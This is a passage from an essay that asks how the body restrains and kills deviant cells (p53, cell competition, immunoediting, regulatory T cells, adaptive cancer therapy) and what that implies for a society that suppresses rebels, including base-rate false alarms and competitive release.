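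Finally, ideas and mutations spread differently. A mutant clone grows because its cells multiply and displace their neighbours, and each daughter cell inherits the mutation whether or not it is harmful. A political idea can spread without changing who is in the population, and the people who hear it can test it, alter it or later give it up. If treatment destroys every cell in a clone, that clone's mutations disappear too, but a government that kills a dissident does not remove her argument from the people who have already heard it.

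## How a body restrains and kills its own cells

Every human gene mutates about ten billion times in a lifetime, yet only about one person in five worldwide develops cancer. This is good evidence for the first half of premise 3, that bodies suppress deviant cells effectively. But anyone who wants a society to copy the body also needs to know how the body suppresses these cells, and how much of that suppression consists of killing them. A deviant cell meets several defences in turn, and the immune system is the last.

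### Tissue structure and stem cells

The lining of the intestine replaces itself every few days. It has millions of tiny pits, each with a few stem cells at the bottom that keep dividing for years. Their offspring move up the wall of the pit, divide several more times, specialise and drop off into the gut. If one of these offspring mutates, the mutation usually leaves the body within about a week.

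Suppose a tissue has to make a million cells. Each time a stem cell divides, one daughter remains a stem cell and the other doubles ten times, which gives 1,024 cells. The tissue then needs only about 980 stem cell divisions. The remaining 99.9% of divisions happen in cells that will soon be gone, so most copying errors happen there too.

Salzet counts this arrangement as a form of enforcement, along with the membranes and protein scaffolds that limit where cells can move. Most cells other than stem cells can also divide only a limited number of times, because the caps on the ends of their chromosomes get shorter with each division. These defences treat all cells alike, so they don't have to detect deviant cells and can't mistake a healthy cell for a deviant one.

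A body's restraints on its cells fail when a mutation stops the cells from leaving their tissue. Most bowel cancers begin with the loss of a gene called *APC*, after which cells that should mature and fall off keep dividing in place.

### p53 and programmed cell death

A damaged cell can also stop dividing or destroy itself. Its main damage sensor is p53, the protein that the *TP53* gene encodes. Healthy cells make p53 all the time, but another protein, MDM2, marks it for destruction within minutes, so little builds up. When DNA breaks, enzymes at the break alter p53 so that MDM2 can't easily bind to it. p53 then builds up and switches on many other genes. Some halt division while the cell repairs its DNA. If the damage is severe, others stop the cell from ever dividing again or start programmed cell death, the cell's orderly self-destruction.

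In programmed cell death, the mitochondria leak a protein that activates enzymes called caspases. Caspases cut up the cell's contents. The cell then breaks into small packets, which neighbouring cells or scavenging immune cells eat. Little spills out, so the process does almost no harm to the surrounding tissue.

About half of all human cancers have a mutation in *TP53*. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome usually inherit one faulty copy of the gene, and about half of women with the syndrome have had cancer by their early thirties. When Lawrence Donehower and colleagues bred mice with no working p53 in 1992, the animals developed almost normally, but about three-quarters had tumours by six months of age.

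It is less clear which of p53's effects prevents these tumours. In 2013 Liz Valente and colleagues bred mice that lacked three genes through which p53 halts division and triggers cell death. Their cells could no longer respond to damage in the usual ways, but the mice did not develop the early tumours seen in mice without p53. Perhaps p53 protects them by improving DNA repair or changing how cells use energy. The evidence that p53 suppresses cancer is very strong, but self-destruction can't explain all of that suppression.

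Self-policing can also fail when a cell's sensor breaks, because the cell can't use that sensor to detect the fault. Something outside the cell then has to respond.

### Elimination by neighbouring cells

Cells can eliminate their neighbors. In 1975 Ginés Morata and Pedro Ripoll studied fruit flies with mutations that make cells grow slowly. A fly made entirely of such cells survives, but the same cells disappear when they grow beside normal ones. Biologists call this cell competition. Depending on the tissue, the winners may take up more of the survival signals, squeeze the losers until they die, or respond to proteins on the losers' surface.

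Cells with cancer-promoting mutations can lose out to normal neighbours. In 2009 Catherine Hogan and colleagues switched on a cancer-promoting form of the gene *Ras* in a few cells in a sheet of cultured kidney cells. The normal cells around them pushed many of them out of the sheet. When every cell had the mutation, all of them stayed in the sheet, so removal depended on contact with normal cells.

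In 2021, Bartomeu Colom, Philip Jones and colleagues observed this kind of competition removing tumours in mice. They gave the mice a carcinogen that produced many microscopic tumours in the oesophagus, most of which soon vanished. Expanding clones in the surrounding tissue had displaced them, and the researchers found no sign that tumour cells were dying in place or that immune cells were attacking them. More tumours disappeared when the team added especially competitive clones, and more survived when they used a drug to reduce competition.

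The clones that removed the tumours were mutants, similar to the *NOTCH1* clones in human cheeks. Although they had broken the rule against outgrowing their neighbours, they made the tissue safer. But competition favours any trait that helps a cell displace its neighbours, even if the trait harms the body. Fruit-fly cells with extra copies of the growth gene *Myc* kill normal neighbours, and a tumour can spread the same way.

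### How immune cells recognise a deviant

The immune system can kill cells anywhere in the body, but first it has to tell them apart from trillions of healthy ones. It does this by inspecting samples of what each cell makes:

1. Enzymes inside the cell cut some of its proteins into short fragments.
2. A transporter, built partly from a protein called TAP1, moves the fragments into a compartment where they attach to MHC class I molecules.
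3. These molecules carry the fragments to the cell's surface and hold them there. Nearly every cell with a nucleus does this.
4. Each killer T cell has a receptor that fits only certain fragments. Most T cells that react strongly to the body's normal fragments die before they mature, so those that remain react mainly to fragments from viruses or mutated proteins.
5. Another immune cell first has to present the fragment to the T cell, together with signs of infection or damage. The T cell then multiplies, and its descendants search the tissues.
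6. When one of them finds a cell displaying that fragment, it releases perforin, which opens pores in the cell's membrane, and enzymes that start programmed cell death.

In the last step, the T cell mostly triggers machinery that the target cell already contains, so a tumour cell that has disabled this machinery is also harder to kill from outside.

Cancer cells produce abnormal protein fragments. According to *Does the Immune System Naturally Protect Against Cancer?* (Corthay, 2014), common solid tumours have on average 30 to 60 mutations that alter a protein. Melanomas and many lung cancers have about 150 because sunlight and tobacco smoke damage DNA. Childhood tumours have about ten. In patients, researchers have found T cells that recognise some of these altered proteins.

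A cancer cell could avoid killer T cells by displaying no MHC molecules. But natural killer cells, another kind of immune cell, have receptors that inhibit their attack when they bind MHC class I. In 1986 Klas Kärre and colleagues injected mice with lymphoma cells that had lost most of their MHC. The mice rejected them, while similar cells with normal MHC grew into tumours, and the difference depended on natural killer cells. Kärre called this the recognition of "missing self". A natural killer cell also needs an activating signal to attack. Its NKG2D receptor, for example, detects stress proteins that damaged cells often display.

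| What the cell displays | Killer T cells | Natural killer cells |
|---|---|---|
| MHC with normal fragments | Leave it alone | Usually leave it alone |
| MHC with abnormal fragments | Can attack | Usually leave it alone |
| No MHC | Cannot detect it | Can attack, especially if it displays stress proteins |

The two are hard to evade together because the mutation that defeats one exposes the cell to the other. A second mutation becomes likely only after the first has produced a large clone. If natural killer cells destroy a cell as soon as it loses its MHC, that clone never forms, and to survive, the cell would need a second protective change almost at once.

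But a person inherits up to six main variants of MHC class I, and each holds different fragments. A tumour that loses only the variant displaying its most abnormal fragment may escape the T cells and keep enough MHC to restrain natural killer cells. Corthay notes that many human tumours have lost part or all of chromosome 6, which carries most of the MHC genes. The contribution of natural killer cells is also uncertain. In *Type 1 Innate Lymphoid Cells Limit the Antitumoral Immune Response*, mice without these cells got somewhat more tumours than normal mice at the lowest dose of a carcinogen, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there was no difference at higher doses.

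### Elimination, equilibrium and escape

In the 1950s Macfarlane Burnet and Lewis Thomas proposed that immune cells continually find and destroy new cancers, an idea that became known as immune surveillance. Most researchers lost interest after 1974, when Osias Stutman gave the carcinogen MCA to normal mice and to nude mice, which have few T cells because they lack a thymus. The two groups developed tumours equally often and equally fast. But nude mice have some working T cells, and Stutman injected his animals as newborns and followed them for a shorter time than later researchers did.

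Vijay Shankaran, Robert Schreiber and colleagues repeated the test with mice that had no working T cells or B cells (the cells that make antibodies), because they lacked a gene called *RAG2*. They also bred mice that lacked a second gene, *Stat1*, which cells need in order to respond to interferon-gamma, a signal that makes tumour cells more visible to T cells. Washington University in St. Louis' *Four Key Findings* gives the results:

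| Mice | Tumours after MCA | Tumours without MCA |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19% | 2 of 11, neither cancerous |
| No *RAG2* | 58% | 12 of 12, half of them cancerous |
| No *RAG2* or *Stat1* | 72% | 11 of 11, six with breast cancers |

The team then moved tumours into healthy mice. Every tumour from a normal mouse kept growing, but the healthy mice rejected 8 of 20 from mice without *RAG2*. In normal mice, immune cells had apparently killed the most visible tumour cells and left those that were harder to detect. *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity* (2001) therefore describes immunity as both defending against tumours and selecting for those that can survive it. When the researchers added TAP1 to some of the aggressive tumours, so that they displayed more fragments, healthy mice rejected them too.

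Schreiber and his colleagues called the whole process immunoediting and divided it into three phases. In elimination, immune cells destroy the deviant cells. In equilibrium, they hold the survivors in check without destroying them. In escape, some of the survivors change enough to grow despite the immune system.

Equilibrium was mostly a conjecture until 2007, when Catherine Koebel and colleagues gave mice a low dose of MCA. They set aside those that developed obvious tumours and kept the rest, many of which had small, stable lumps at the injection site. After 200 days they used antibodies to remove T cells and interferon-gamma. *Different evasion strategies in multiple myeloma* reports that tumours then quickly appeared in half the mice. According to *Lessons from Cancer Immunoediting in Cutaneous Melanoma*, the same treatment made no difference to mice that had never had T cells, so the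 antibodies were not causing cancer themselves. Even when the team waited 400 days, a large part of a mouse's life, some tumours still grew, according to Lab Online's *Editing cancer with the immune system*.

Other laboratories have had trouble confirming the first phase. *A critical analysis of the tumour immunosurveillance controversy for 3-MCA-induced sarcomas* (Schreiber and Podack, 2009; a different Schreiber) compared the published experiments. Zhihai Qin and Thomas Blankenstein found in 2004 that mice without T cells got tumours about as often as normal mice, and another group had found the same. No two studies used the same combination of dose, breed of mouse and injection site. Even in one laboratory, results with the same breed and method varied by as much as 35%. In the studies that tried several doses, normal mice lost their advantage at the highest dose.

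The results also depend on what counts as a tumour. Koebel's team ignored lumps smaller than about 0.3 square centimetres. Counting every lump would have raised the share of normal mice with tumours from 18% to 56% in one group and from 21% to 47% in another. Blankenstein also explained the protection differently, proposing that the immune system walls off the injected chemical before it can damage many cells. That might explain why normal mice get fewer tumours, but not why they reject tumours grown in immune-deficient mice or why stable lumps grow when the T cells are removed.

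So the evidence for equilibrium and for selection by the immune system is stronger than the evidence on how many cancers it eliminates. Corthay believes that preventing cancer is one of the immune system's primary functions, but accepts that nobody has convincingly observed immune cells destroying a precancerous growth in a living animal. Contrary to Corthay's view, *The Initial Immune Reaction to a New Tumor Antigen Is Always Stimulatory* argues that a weak early immune response helps a tumour to grow.

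### Cancer in transplant recipients

People who receive an organ take drugs for life to stop their immune systems from rejecting it, which offers a rough test in humans. Researchers matched the American transplant registry for 1987 to 2008 with 13 state and regional cancer registries. After 175,732 transplants, the recipients developed about twice as many cancers as similar people in the general population, or roughly seven extra cases a year per thousand recipients. Adding up the figures for individual cancers gives this breakdown:

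| Cancers | Expected cases | Observed cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to infections | 530 | 3,127 | 5.9 |
| All others | 4,550 | 7,529 | 1.7 |
| Total | 5,080 | 10,656 | 2.1 |

Cancers linked to infections, nearly all viral, would normally make up a tenth of the total but account for almost half of the excess. Kaposi sarcoma, which is caused by a herpesvirus, was 61 times as common as expected. Non-Hodgkin lymphoma was 7.5 times as common, and Corthay attributes most lymphomas after transplants to the Epstein–Barr virus. In these cases the drugs probably weaken the body's defence against the virus, so these cancers are weak evidence on whether immune cells recognise mutated cells. Breast and prostate cancer, two of the most common cancers, were slightly rarer than expected.

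The figure of 5.9 is also somewhat too high because it includes hundreds of liver cancers diagnosed within six months of a liver transplant, most of which were probably already present in the old liver. Without liver cancer, the ratio is about 4.9.

The smaller excess in other cancers is harder to interpret. Recipients see doctors often, so doctors find more of their tumours, and some of the drugs may cause cancer directly. The transplant registry did not record smoking, which can lead both to a lung transplant and to lung cancer. But Stephens, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cancer-related mortality among solid organ transplant recipients* that recipients are also more likely to die of cancer, so closer monitoring can't fully explain the excess. HIV damages immunity without transplant drugs, and Corthay cites a study of 37,000 infected American veterans in which lung cancer was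 more common even after allowing for smoking. Immune cells probably suppress some cancers that no virus causes, but the effect looks modest for most of them.

### How tumours escape

By the time doctors find a tumour, it has usually evaded the immune system. Besides losing MHC molecules, some tumours secrete substances that suppress immune cells, and many exploit a control that protects healthy tissue. Activated T cells have a receptor called PD-1. When a protein called PD-L1 on another cell binds to it, the T cell becomes less active, which normally limits damage during a long infection. T cells attacking a tumour release interferon-gamma, which makes many cells display more PD-L1, so the attack may lead surviving tumour cells to suppress the T cells.

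Checkpoint drugs are antibodies that block PD-1, PD-L1 or a similar brake called CTLA-4. In a trial of 945 people with advanced melanoma, 43% of those given drugs against both PD-1 and CTLA-4 were alive ten years later, compared with 19% of those given only the CTLA-4 drug. Before these drugs, most patients with the disease died within about a year. Many patients' T cells had evidently recognised the tumour but been held back. But the drugs often fail, particularly against tumours with few mutations, and they can make T cells attack healthy organs.

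An ordinary tumour has only its host's lifetime to evolve ways to escape the body's defences, but a contagious tumour can keep evolving for much longer. Tasmanian devils bite each other's faces when they fight, and since at least 1996 these bites have spread a facial tumour. The tumour cells themselves move from one animal to the next, and all of them descend from a single devil that died long ago. The disease has killed most of the devils in many areas.

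A devil's immune system should reject these cells as it would a graft from another animal. Devils do reject skin grafts from one another, which counts against biologists' first suspicion that they were too inbred to recognise the cells as foreign. In 2013 Hannah Siddle and colleagues found that the tumour cells display almost no MHC class I. The genes are intact but switched off, and interferon-gamma can switch them on again. Nobody has fully explained why natural killer cells don't attack the cells for their missing MHC. Two complementary defences can therefore both fail against a lineage that has enough time and enough hosts, though a few devils have recovered, some with antibodies against the tumour. A second contagious tumour, discovered in 2014, did display MHC when researchers first examined it.

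### Large animals and Peto's paradox

If every cell were equally likely to become cancerous, large animals would get far more cancer than small ones. Suppose a person's lifetime risk is one in five, and an elephant lives about as long but has 50 times as many cells. The elephant's chance of avoiding cancer would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. A mouse that lived as long as a person would almost never get cancer. In reality, many laboratory mice get cancer within two or three years, and most elephants never do. This mismatch is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who drew attention to it in the 1970s.

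One possible explanation is that large animals have evolved stronger defences. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen, Joshua Schiffman and colleagues reported that African elephants have about 20 copies of the *TP53* gene, where humans have one. After a dose of radiation, about 15% of elephant blood cells destroyed themselves, compared with 7% of cells from healthy people and 3% from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome. Most of the extra copies encode shortened proteins, though, and it isn't certain how much they contribute to the elephants' low cancer rate.

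Bowhead whales, which can live for two centuries, seem to rely on accurate DNA repair instead. Denis Firsanov and colleagues reported in 2025 that whale cells need fewer cancer-promoting changes than human cells to become cancerous, but mutate less often because they repair broken DNA more accurately. If this holds in the living animal, the whale mainly prevents deviant cells from arising, while the elephant may destroy more of them.

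Two studies in 2025 disputed Peto's paradox. George Butler and colleagues compared 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found more cancer in larger species. Zachary Compton and colleagues analysed 16,049 post-mortem examinations of 292 species and also found more cancer in heavier animals, after allowing for the length of pregnancy. A 2022 analysis of 191 species of zoo mammals had found almost no link between body mass and the risk of dying of cancer.

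The disagreement depends partly on how the paradox is defined. If it means that body size makes no difference to cancer risk, the 2025 studies are good evidence against it, though they rely on captive animals and include few individuals for many species. But the increase they found is far smaller than the calculation for the elephant predicts, so large animals must still have a much lower risk per cell. Butler's team also found that lineages whose body size increased quickly over evolutionary time, such as the elephants', had less malignant cancer than their size would suggest.

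### Prevention, self-destruction and killing

No experiment has measured what share of potential cancers each defence stops. The closest substitute is comparing what happens when one is missing. Most mice without p53 have tumours by six months. Mice without T and B cells live longer, and only half of those in Shankaran's study had cancer at 15 months. Most people with one faulty copy of *TP53* develop cancer. The American transplant recipients had about 70% more cancers not linked to infection than expected, over an average follow-up of about four years after each transplant.

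These comparisons are rough, because transplant drugs weaken the immune system without removing it and p53 does several jobs. The layers of defence also aren't independent. Kaplan, Shankaran and colleagues (1998), in *Demonstration of an interferon γ-dependent tumor surveillance system in immunocompetent mice*, found that mice without p53 got tumours even sooner if they were also insensitive to interferon-gamma, which suggests that immune cells catch some of the cells that the inner defences miss. Still, the order of importance seems fairly clear. Tissue structure, DNA repair and the cell's own responses to damage provide most of the protection, and neighbouring cells remove some of the abnormal cells that remain. Immune killing matters greatly for cancers that viruses cause and less for most others. Robert Schreiber himself doubts that the immune system evolved to deal with cancer, because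 the disease mostly strikes after animals have reproduced, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Immune system can drive cancers into dormant state*.

Bodies suppress deviant cells effectively, at least until old age. But the argument about rebels relies on the immune system, which accounts for less of this suppression than the body's other restraints and leaves behind the cells that are hardest to detect. A government that copied the body's proportions would put most of its effort into rules that limit the damage anyone can do, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment, and comparatively little into hunting down offenders.

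## Mistakes and costs of suppression

A defence that stops most cancers can still do great harm if it also destroys healthy tissue. The argument about rebels holds only if bodies suppress deviant cells accurately as well as effectively, and without overburdening the body. The immune system's accuracy depends on self-tolerance, which keeps it from attacking the body's own healthy cells.

### How the body screens its T cells

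Each T cell assembles its receptor by joining gene segments more or less at random. In theory, this could produce more than 10¹⁵ different receptors, according to the Nobel Prize's *Immune tolerance* (2025). This variety lets the body recognise viruses it has never encountered, but some receptors inevitably bind to the body's own healthy tissue.

Developing T cells therefore go through a test in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone. *AIRE's Complex Role Beyond Promiscuous Gene Expression* describes the possible results. Cells that bind too weakly to the body's own MHC molecules and protein fragments die, since they would be of little use. Those that bind moderately well survive. Those that bind very strongly either die or become regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells. More than nine in ten developing T cells die in the thymus.

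A gene called *AIRE* causes some thymus cells to make thousands of proteins normally found in other tissues, such as the liver or the eye, so that T cells are exposed to them. People with two faulty copies of *AIRE* develop a rare disease in which immune cells attack several organs, often including the adrenal glands.

The test misses some dangerous T cells. *AIRE transcriptional condensates in central tolerance* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of these tissue proteins appears in only about 1–3% of the cells that display them. If the figure is 2% and a T cell meets 100 display cells at random, the chance that none of them carries a particular protein is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. After 200 meetings it is still nearly 2%. Other thymus cells pick up and display some of the proteins too, which reduces the chance of a miss but doesn't eliminate it.

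Researchers can measure this leak by comparing men with women. Only men make proteins from the Y chromosome, so a man's thymus should remove the T cells that recognise them. *Cross-Reactivity of TCR Repertoire* reports that killer T cells against one such protein were only three times rarer in men than in women. *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage* cites one group's estimate, apparently for mice, that up to 4% of killer T cells outside the thymus recognise the body's own tissue. Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*, find "surprisingly limited" evidence that the thymus leaves real gaps in what T cells can recognise.

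A stricter test of T cells might do more harm than good, because the body can't use the receptors it discards to fight infections. Instead, it keeps many risky T cells and restrains them.

### Regulatory T cells

Evidence for this restraint came from experiments on newborn mice. Removing the thymus should have weakened their immune systems, but when researchers removed it three days after birth, the mice developed autoimmune disease, in which immune cells attack healthy tissue. Shimon Sakaguchi then found that T cells from healthy mice could prevent the disease.

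In 1995 Sakaguchi and his colleagues identified the protective cells, which carry two surface proteins, CD4 and CD25. They took CD4 cells, removed those that also carried CD25, and gave the rest to mice that had no thymus. The mice developed inflammation of the thyroid, stomach and other organs, but they stayed healthy if the researchers added the missing cells soon enough.

In 2001, Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell traced a similar failure, a fatal disease of male mice, to a gene they named *Foxp3*. They also showed that faults in the human version cause IPEX, a severe autoimmune disease of boys. Later work showed that regulatory T cells need this gene to develop.

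Much of the immune system's accuracy comes from controls on its own cells. The body destroys most T cells before they leave the thymus, and regulatory T cells restrain the survivors. A writer who wants society to copy the immune system should want strict selection and supervision of the police at least as much as vigorous pursuit of rebels.

### Autoimmune disease and checkpoint drugs

These controls fail often enough to make autoimmune disease common. *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States* estimates from the records of six large medical systems that 4.6% of Americans, or more than 15 million people, were diagnosed with at least one autoimmune disease between 2011 and mid-2022. About a third of them had more than one. *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases* reports that 8.6% of people with statutory health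 insurance in Germany had a diagnosis of at least one of 31 autoimmune diseases in 2022.

The two figures differ partly because researchers count different diseases and use different records. Neither includes people with undiagnosed disease. Both also measure how many people are ill, which is a poor guide to the error rate per cell. Even in someone with type 1 diabetes, immune cells leave most tissues alone. But the few cells they destroy in the pancreas make insulin, and losing them is fatal without treatment.

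Checkpoint drugs, which release the brakes on T cells, show how much damage those brakes normally prevent. In the melanoma trial described earlier, 59% of patients given drugs against both PD-1 and CTLA-4 had severe or life-threatening side effects of treatment within five years, compared with 28% of those given the CTLA-4 drug alone and 23% of those given the PD-1 drug alone. Not every side effect was an immune attack, but inflammation of the bowel and liver was common. The risk is worth taking for a patient whose cancer would probably kill her within a year, but not for a healthy person.

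Tumours exploit regulatory T cells as well as PD-1. The Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025) explains that tumours can attract large numbers of these cells, which protect the tumours from the immune system. Strengthening immune restraint to protect healthy tissue may therefore also help a tumour.

Mistaken attacks can also create new deviant cells. In ulcerative colitis, inflammation repeatedly damages the lining of the large bowel. Cells divide more often to replace the damaged ones, and this extra division and the chemical stress of inflammation make mutations more likely. People with long-standing colitis therefore have a higher risk of bowel cancer.

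### Three theories of what the immune system detects

To call an attack mistaken, we need to know what the immune system responds to. Immunologists disagree about this, and their theories imply different lines between friend and enemy.

Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the immune system learns early in life which molecules belong to the body ("self") and later attacks those that do not ("non-self"). In 1949 he and Frank Fenner predicted that an animal would tolerate foreign cells implanted in it as an embryo. Peter Medawar's team confirmed this in 1953 by injecting mouse foetuses with cells from another strain. After birth, the mice accepted skin from that strain but rejected skin from a third strain. In this theory, "self" therefore depends on what was present early in life as well as on the animal's genes.

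In 1994, Polly Matzinger proposed the danger model, in which immune cells respond to signs of damage, such as the contents that spill from a cell that bursts as it dies. Under this model, a foreign molecule that arrives without such signs should not provoke an attack.

The philosopher of biology Thomas Pradeu and his colleagues offer a third account, the discontinuity theory. In *Immunology and individuality*, he writes that the immune system attacks when the molecules its receptors encounter change suddenly, and tolerates molecules that persist or appear slowly. *The immune system as a regulator of normal physiology* connects this to Weber's law, under which how noticeable a change is depends on its size relative to what was there before, so one extra voice is easier to notice in a quiet library than in a crowded bar.

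In their simplest forms, the theories make these predictions:

| | Self and non-self | Danger | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut bacteria | Attack, because they are foreign | Tolerate while they do no damage | Tolerate while they remain steady |
| Foetus | Attack proteins inherited from the father | Tolerate if it is healthy | Tolerate because it grows gradually |
| Slow-growing tumour | Attack only altered proteins | Tolerate until it damages tissue | Tolerate because it changes slowly |
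| Peaceful outsider | Attack, unless present from early on | Tolerate | Attack after a sudden arrival |
| Destructive insider | Tolerate | Attack | Attack sudden damage but tolerate gradual damage |

Gut bacteria are the clearest difficulty for Burnet's theory. A defender can reply that mucus and antibodies keep most of them away from the tissue, so they are hardly inside the body. They do provoke a fierce response if they enter the blood. They also raise a problem for Pradeu, because a newborn acquires huge numbers of them within days. He has to add that a newborn's immune system is unusually tolerant.

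A healthy foetus is half foreign and does no damage, yet research on mice suggests that the mother's immune system would attack it without active restraint. In 2004 Varuna Aluvihare and colleagues found that pregnancies in mice without regulatory T cells failed when the father came from a different strain, but not when he came from the same one. The mothers' immune cells had evidently recognised the father's proteins. Although pregnancy seems to favour Matzinger's claim that harmless foreign tissue provokes no response, this result fits Burnet's distinction better, once regulatory T cells are added to it.

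The discontinuity theory seems to explain why the immune system might tolerate slow-growing tumours, but it doesn't easily explain how T cells keep stable ones in check. *Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity* presents a mathematical model in which a fast-growing challenge provokes an attack and a slow-growing one leads to tolerance. In some conditions, the slow-growing challenge also weakens the response to a fast-growing one. But in Koebel's experiment, T cells held small, stable tumours in check for 200 days or more. If steady exposure always led to tolerance, those tumours should have escaped. Pradeu could reply that the tumours kept changing on a scale too small to see, though this makes the theory harder to test.

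The conference report *Bordeaux 2018* records Pradeu's claim that his theory explains responses that occur without danger. That may be true, but none of the three theories explains every case alone. The body seems to combine their criteria, since a killer T cell normally needs to detect both an unfamiliar fragment and signs of infection or damage before it multiplies.

Someone who wants to model society on the immune system has to choose a theory, and the choice decides whom to suppress. A nationalist could cite Burnet to justify suppressing a law-abiding immigrant, while a liberal could cite Matzinger to defend her. An embezzler who steals slightly more each year would go unnoticed under both Burnet's criterion and Pradeu's. Most of us would prefer to judge people by the harm they do, but our reasons are moral, and we would keep that view even if Matzinger turned out to be wrong about T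 cells.

### False alarms when rebels are rare

Even a society that knows exactly what threat it is looking for will make many mistakes if the threat is rare. Suppose that 100 members of a population of 10 million are dangerous, and that a test catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test will flag about 100,000 harmless members along with 99 dangerous ones.

It finds 99 of the 100 dangerous people. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, which is 99,999 people. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is therefore

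99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1%

or about one in a thousand. Calling the test "99% accurate" is true and badly misleading. For even half of those flagged to be dangerous, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 100,000.

Repeating the search with different evidence helps a great deal. The table shows the results if a person has to fail every test, the tests have the same error rates, and their errors are independent.

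| Tests failed | Dangerous people caught | Harmless people flagged | Share of those flagged who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Two | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Three | 97 | 10 | 91% |

Requiring three tests lets two additional dangerous people escape but spares nearly 100,000 harmless ones. The body gets a similar benefit by requiring more than one signal before a T cell attacks. But independent evidence is hard to get. If two informers repeat the same rumour, or two computer programs learn from the same biased records, the second adds almost no new information.

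### Losses that a body can replace

A human body has about 7 trillion cells with a nucleus, so wrongly killing 1% of them would destroy 70 billion. Ron Sender and Ron Milo estimated in 2021 that the body replaces about 330 billion cells every day, nearly five times as many. Most of these are blood cells, and much of the rest are cells from the lining of the gut. Stem cells make replacements that do the same work, and the lost cells have no separate genetic interest in surviving.

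When the immune system attacks healthy cells by mistake, the harm depends much more on whether the body can replace them than on how many it loses. In coeliac disease, gluten provokes an immune attack on the lining of the small intestine. The lining usually heals once the patient stops eating gluten. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys insulin-producing cells, which do not grow back in useful numbers, so the patient needs insulin for life.

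Even apart from the moral wrong done to each victim, a false positive rate that a body could easily survive might ruin a society. A society that wrongly kills an engineer can fill her post, but it may lose her knowledge, and her children can't replace her. Citizens who see harmless people punished may also stop reporting crimes or leave the country, whereas a liver cell doesn't change its behaviour because the cell killed beside it was harmless.

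### When eradication favours resistant cells

Suppression can also fail when it kills sensitive cells and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Suppose that one cell in 100 in a tumour resists a drug, and a full dose kills all the others. If the survivors double every 76 days, the tumour returns to its original size in about 500 days, and the drug no longer works. Biologists call this competitive release, because the resistant cells no longer have to compete with sensitive ones.

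The mathematical model behind the main trial of adaptive therapy in prostate cancer shows why leaving sensitive cells alive might prevent this. In simplified form, the growth rate of the resistant cells is proportional to

1 − (*R* + *αS*)/*K*

where *R* and *S* are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells and *K* is the number the tumour can support. The coefficient *α* measures how strongly a sensitive cell holds back resistant ones, compared with another resistant cell. The resistant population shrinks whenever *R* + *αS* is larger than *K*.

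Let *K* be 10,000 and *R* be 100. If *α* is 2, the resistant population shrinks only when there are more than 4,950 sensitive cells. If *α* is 6, about 1,650 are enough. If the drug has killed every sensitive cell, the resistant ones grow at 99% of their maximum rate.

*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial's longer-term results. All the men had advanced prostate cancer that had initially responded to abiraterone, a drug that blocks the production of testosterone. Doctors tracked each tumour through PSA, a protein in the blood. They stopped the drug when PSA had fallen by half and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level.

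| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |

The men on adaptive therapy spent 46% of their time off the drug. Four were still cycling on and off it without progression after more than four years, while the cancer had progressed in all 16 men on continuous treatment.

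These differences are large, but the trial was small and not randomised. The comparison group was men at the same hospital who met the entry requirements and had chosen standard treatment. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised the first report, which covered 11 patients. That report omitted blood measurements that help to predict how long such patients live, so the adaptive group might have been healthier. It also compared the adaptive group with 546 men in another trial, many of whom might never have met the requirement for a 50% fall in PSA. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomised trial had tested the alternative.

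Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Mistry*, acknowledged using "imperfect controls". They showed that the two groups at their hospital had similar PSA levels, tumour grades and sites of spread, but doctors had not routinely measured one of the blood markers in the comparison group. They had planned a randomised study but dropped it because doctors had begun to prescribe abiraterone earlier in the disease. The later report has more patients and longer follow-up but still no random assignment, so Mistry's main objection stands.

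*Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* notes that earlier trials had also stopped and restarted hormone treatment, with little or no difference in outcome. Zhang and colleagues blame the design of those trials. In one, men took the drugs for eight months before their first break, and simulations suggest that this nearly wiped out the sensitive cells. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the same family of models that the new trial was supposed to test.

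Adaptive therapy also assumes that resistant cells do worse than sensitive ones when there is no drug. Without that disadvantage, leaving sensitive cells alive would do much less to hold the resistant ones back. Nobody measured the disadvantage directly in the prostate cancers. Zhang and colleagues inferred it by fitting their model to the patients' PSA, which gave an *α* of about 6. Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues found more direct evidence in ovarian cancer, where cells resistant to the drug carboplatin were less fit (*Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, 2025).

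Eradication can still be the right approach. Surgeons cure many early tumours by removing them completely, and chemotherapy cures most testicular cancers. Containment makes sense when some resistant cells would almost certainly survive an attempt to eradicate the tumour.

A government that arrests a movement's moderates may cause competitive release by removing the people who were drawing recruits away from the violent wing. We would have to study movements themselves to find out whether moderates and militants compete for the same supporters. Arrests might also turn moderates into militants. Tumours offer a partial parallel, because, as Salzet points out, some cancer cells survive treatment by switching temporarily into a drug-tolerant state without any new mutation.

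## Computer defences modelled on immune systems

Computer scientists have copied the immune system since the early 1990s to protect machines from viruses and intruders. Anyone who copies it also takes on its trouble with rare threats and false alarms. These scientists use the body as a source of designs that they can test on computers. Their results also bear on premise 3, because a method that is accurate in a body may not be accurate elsewhere.

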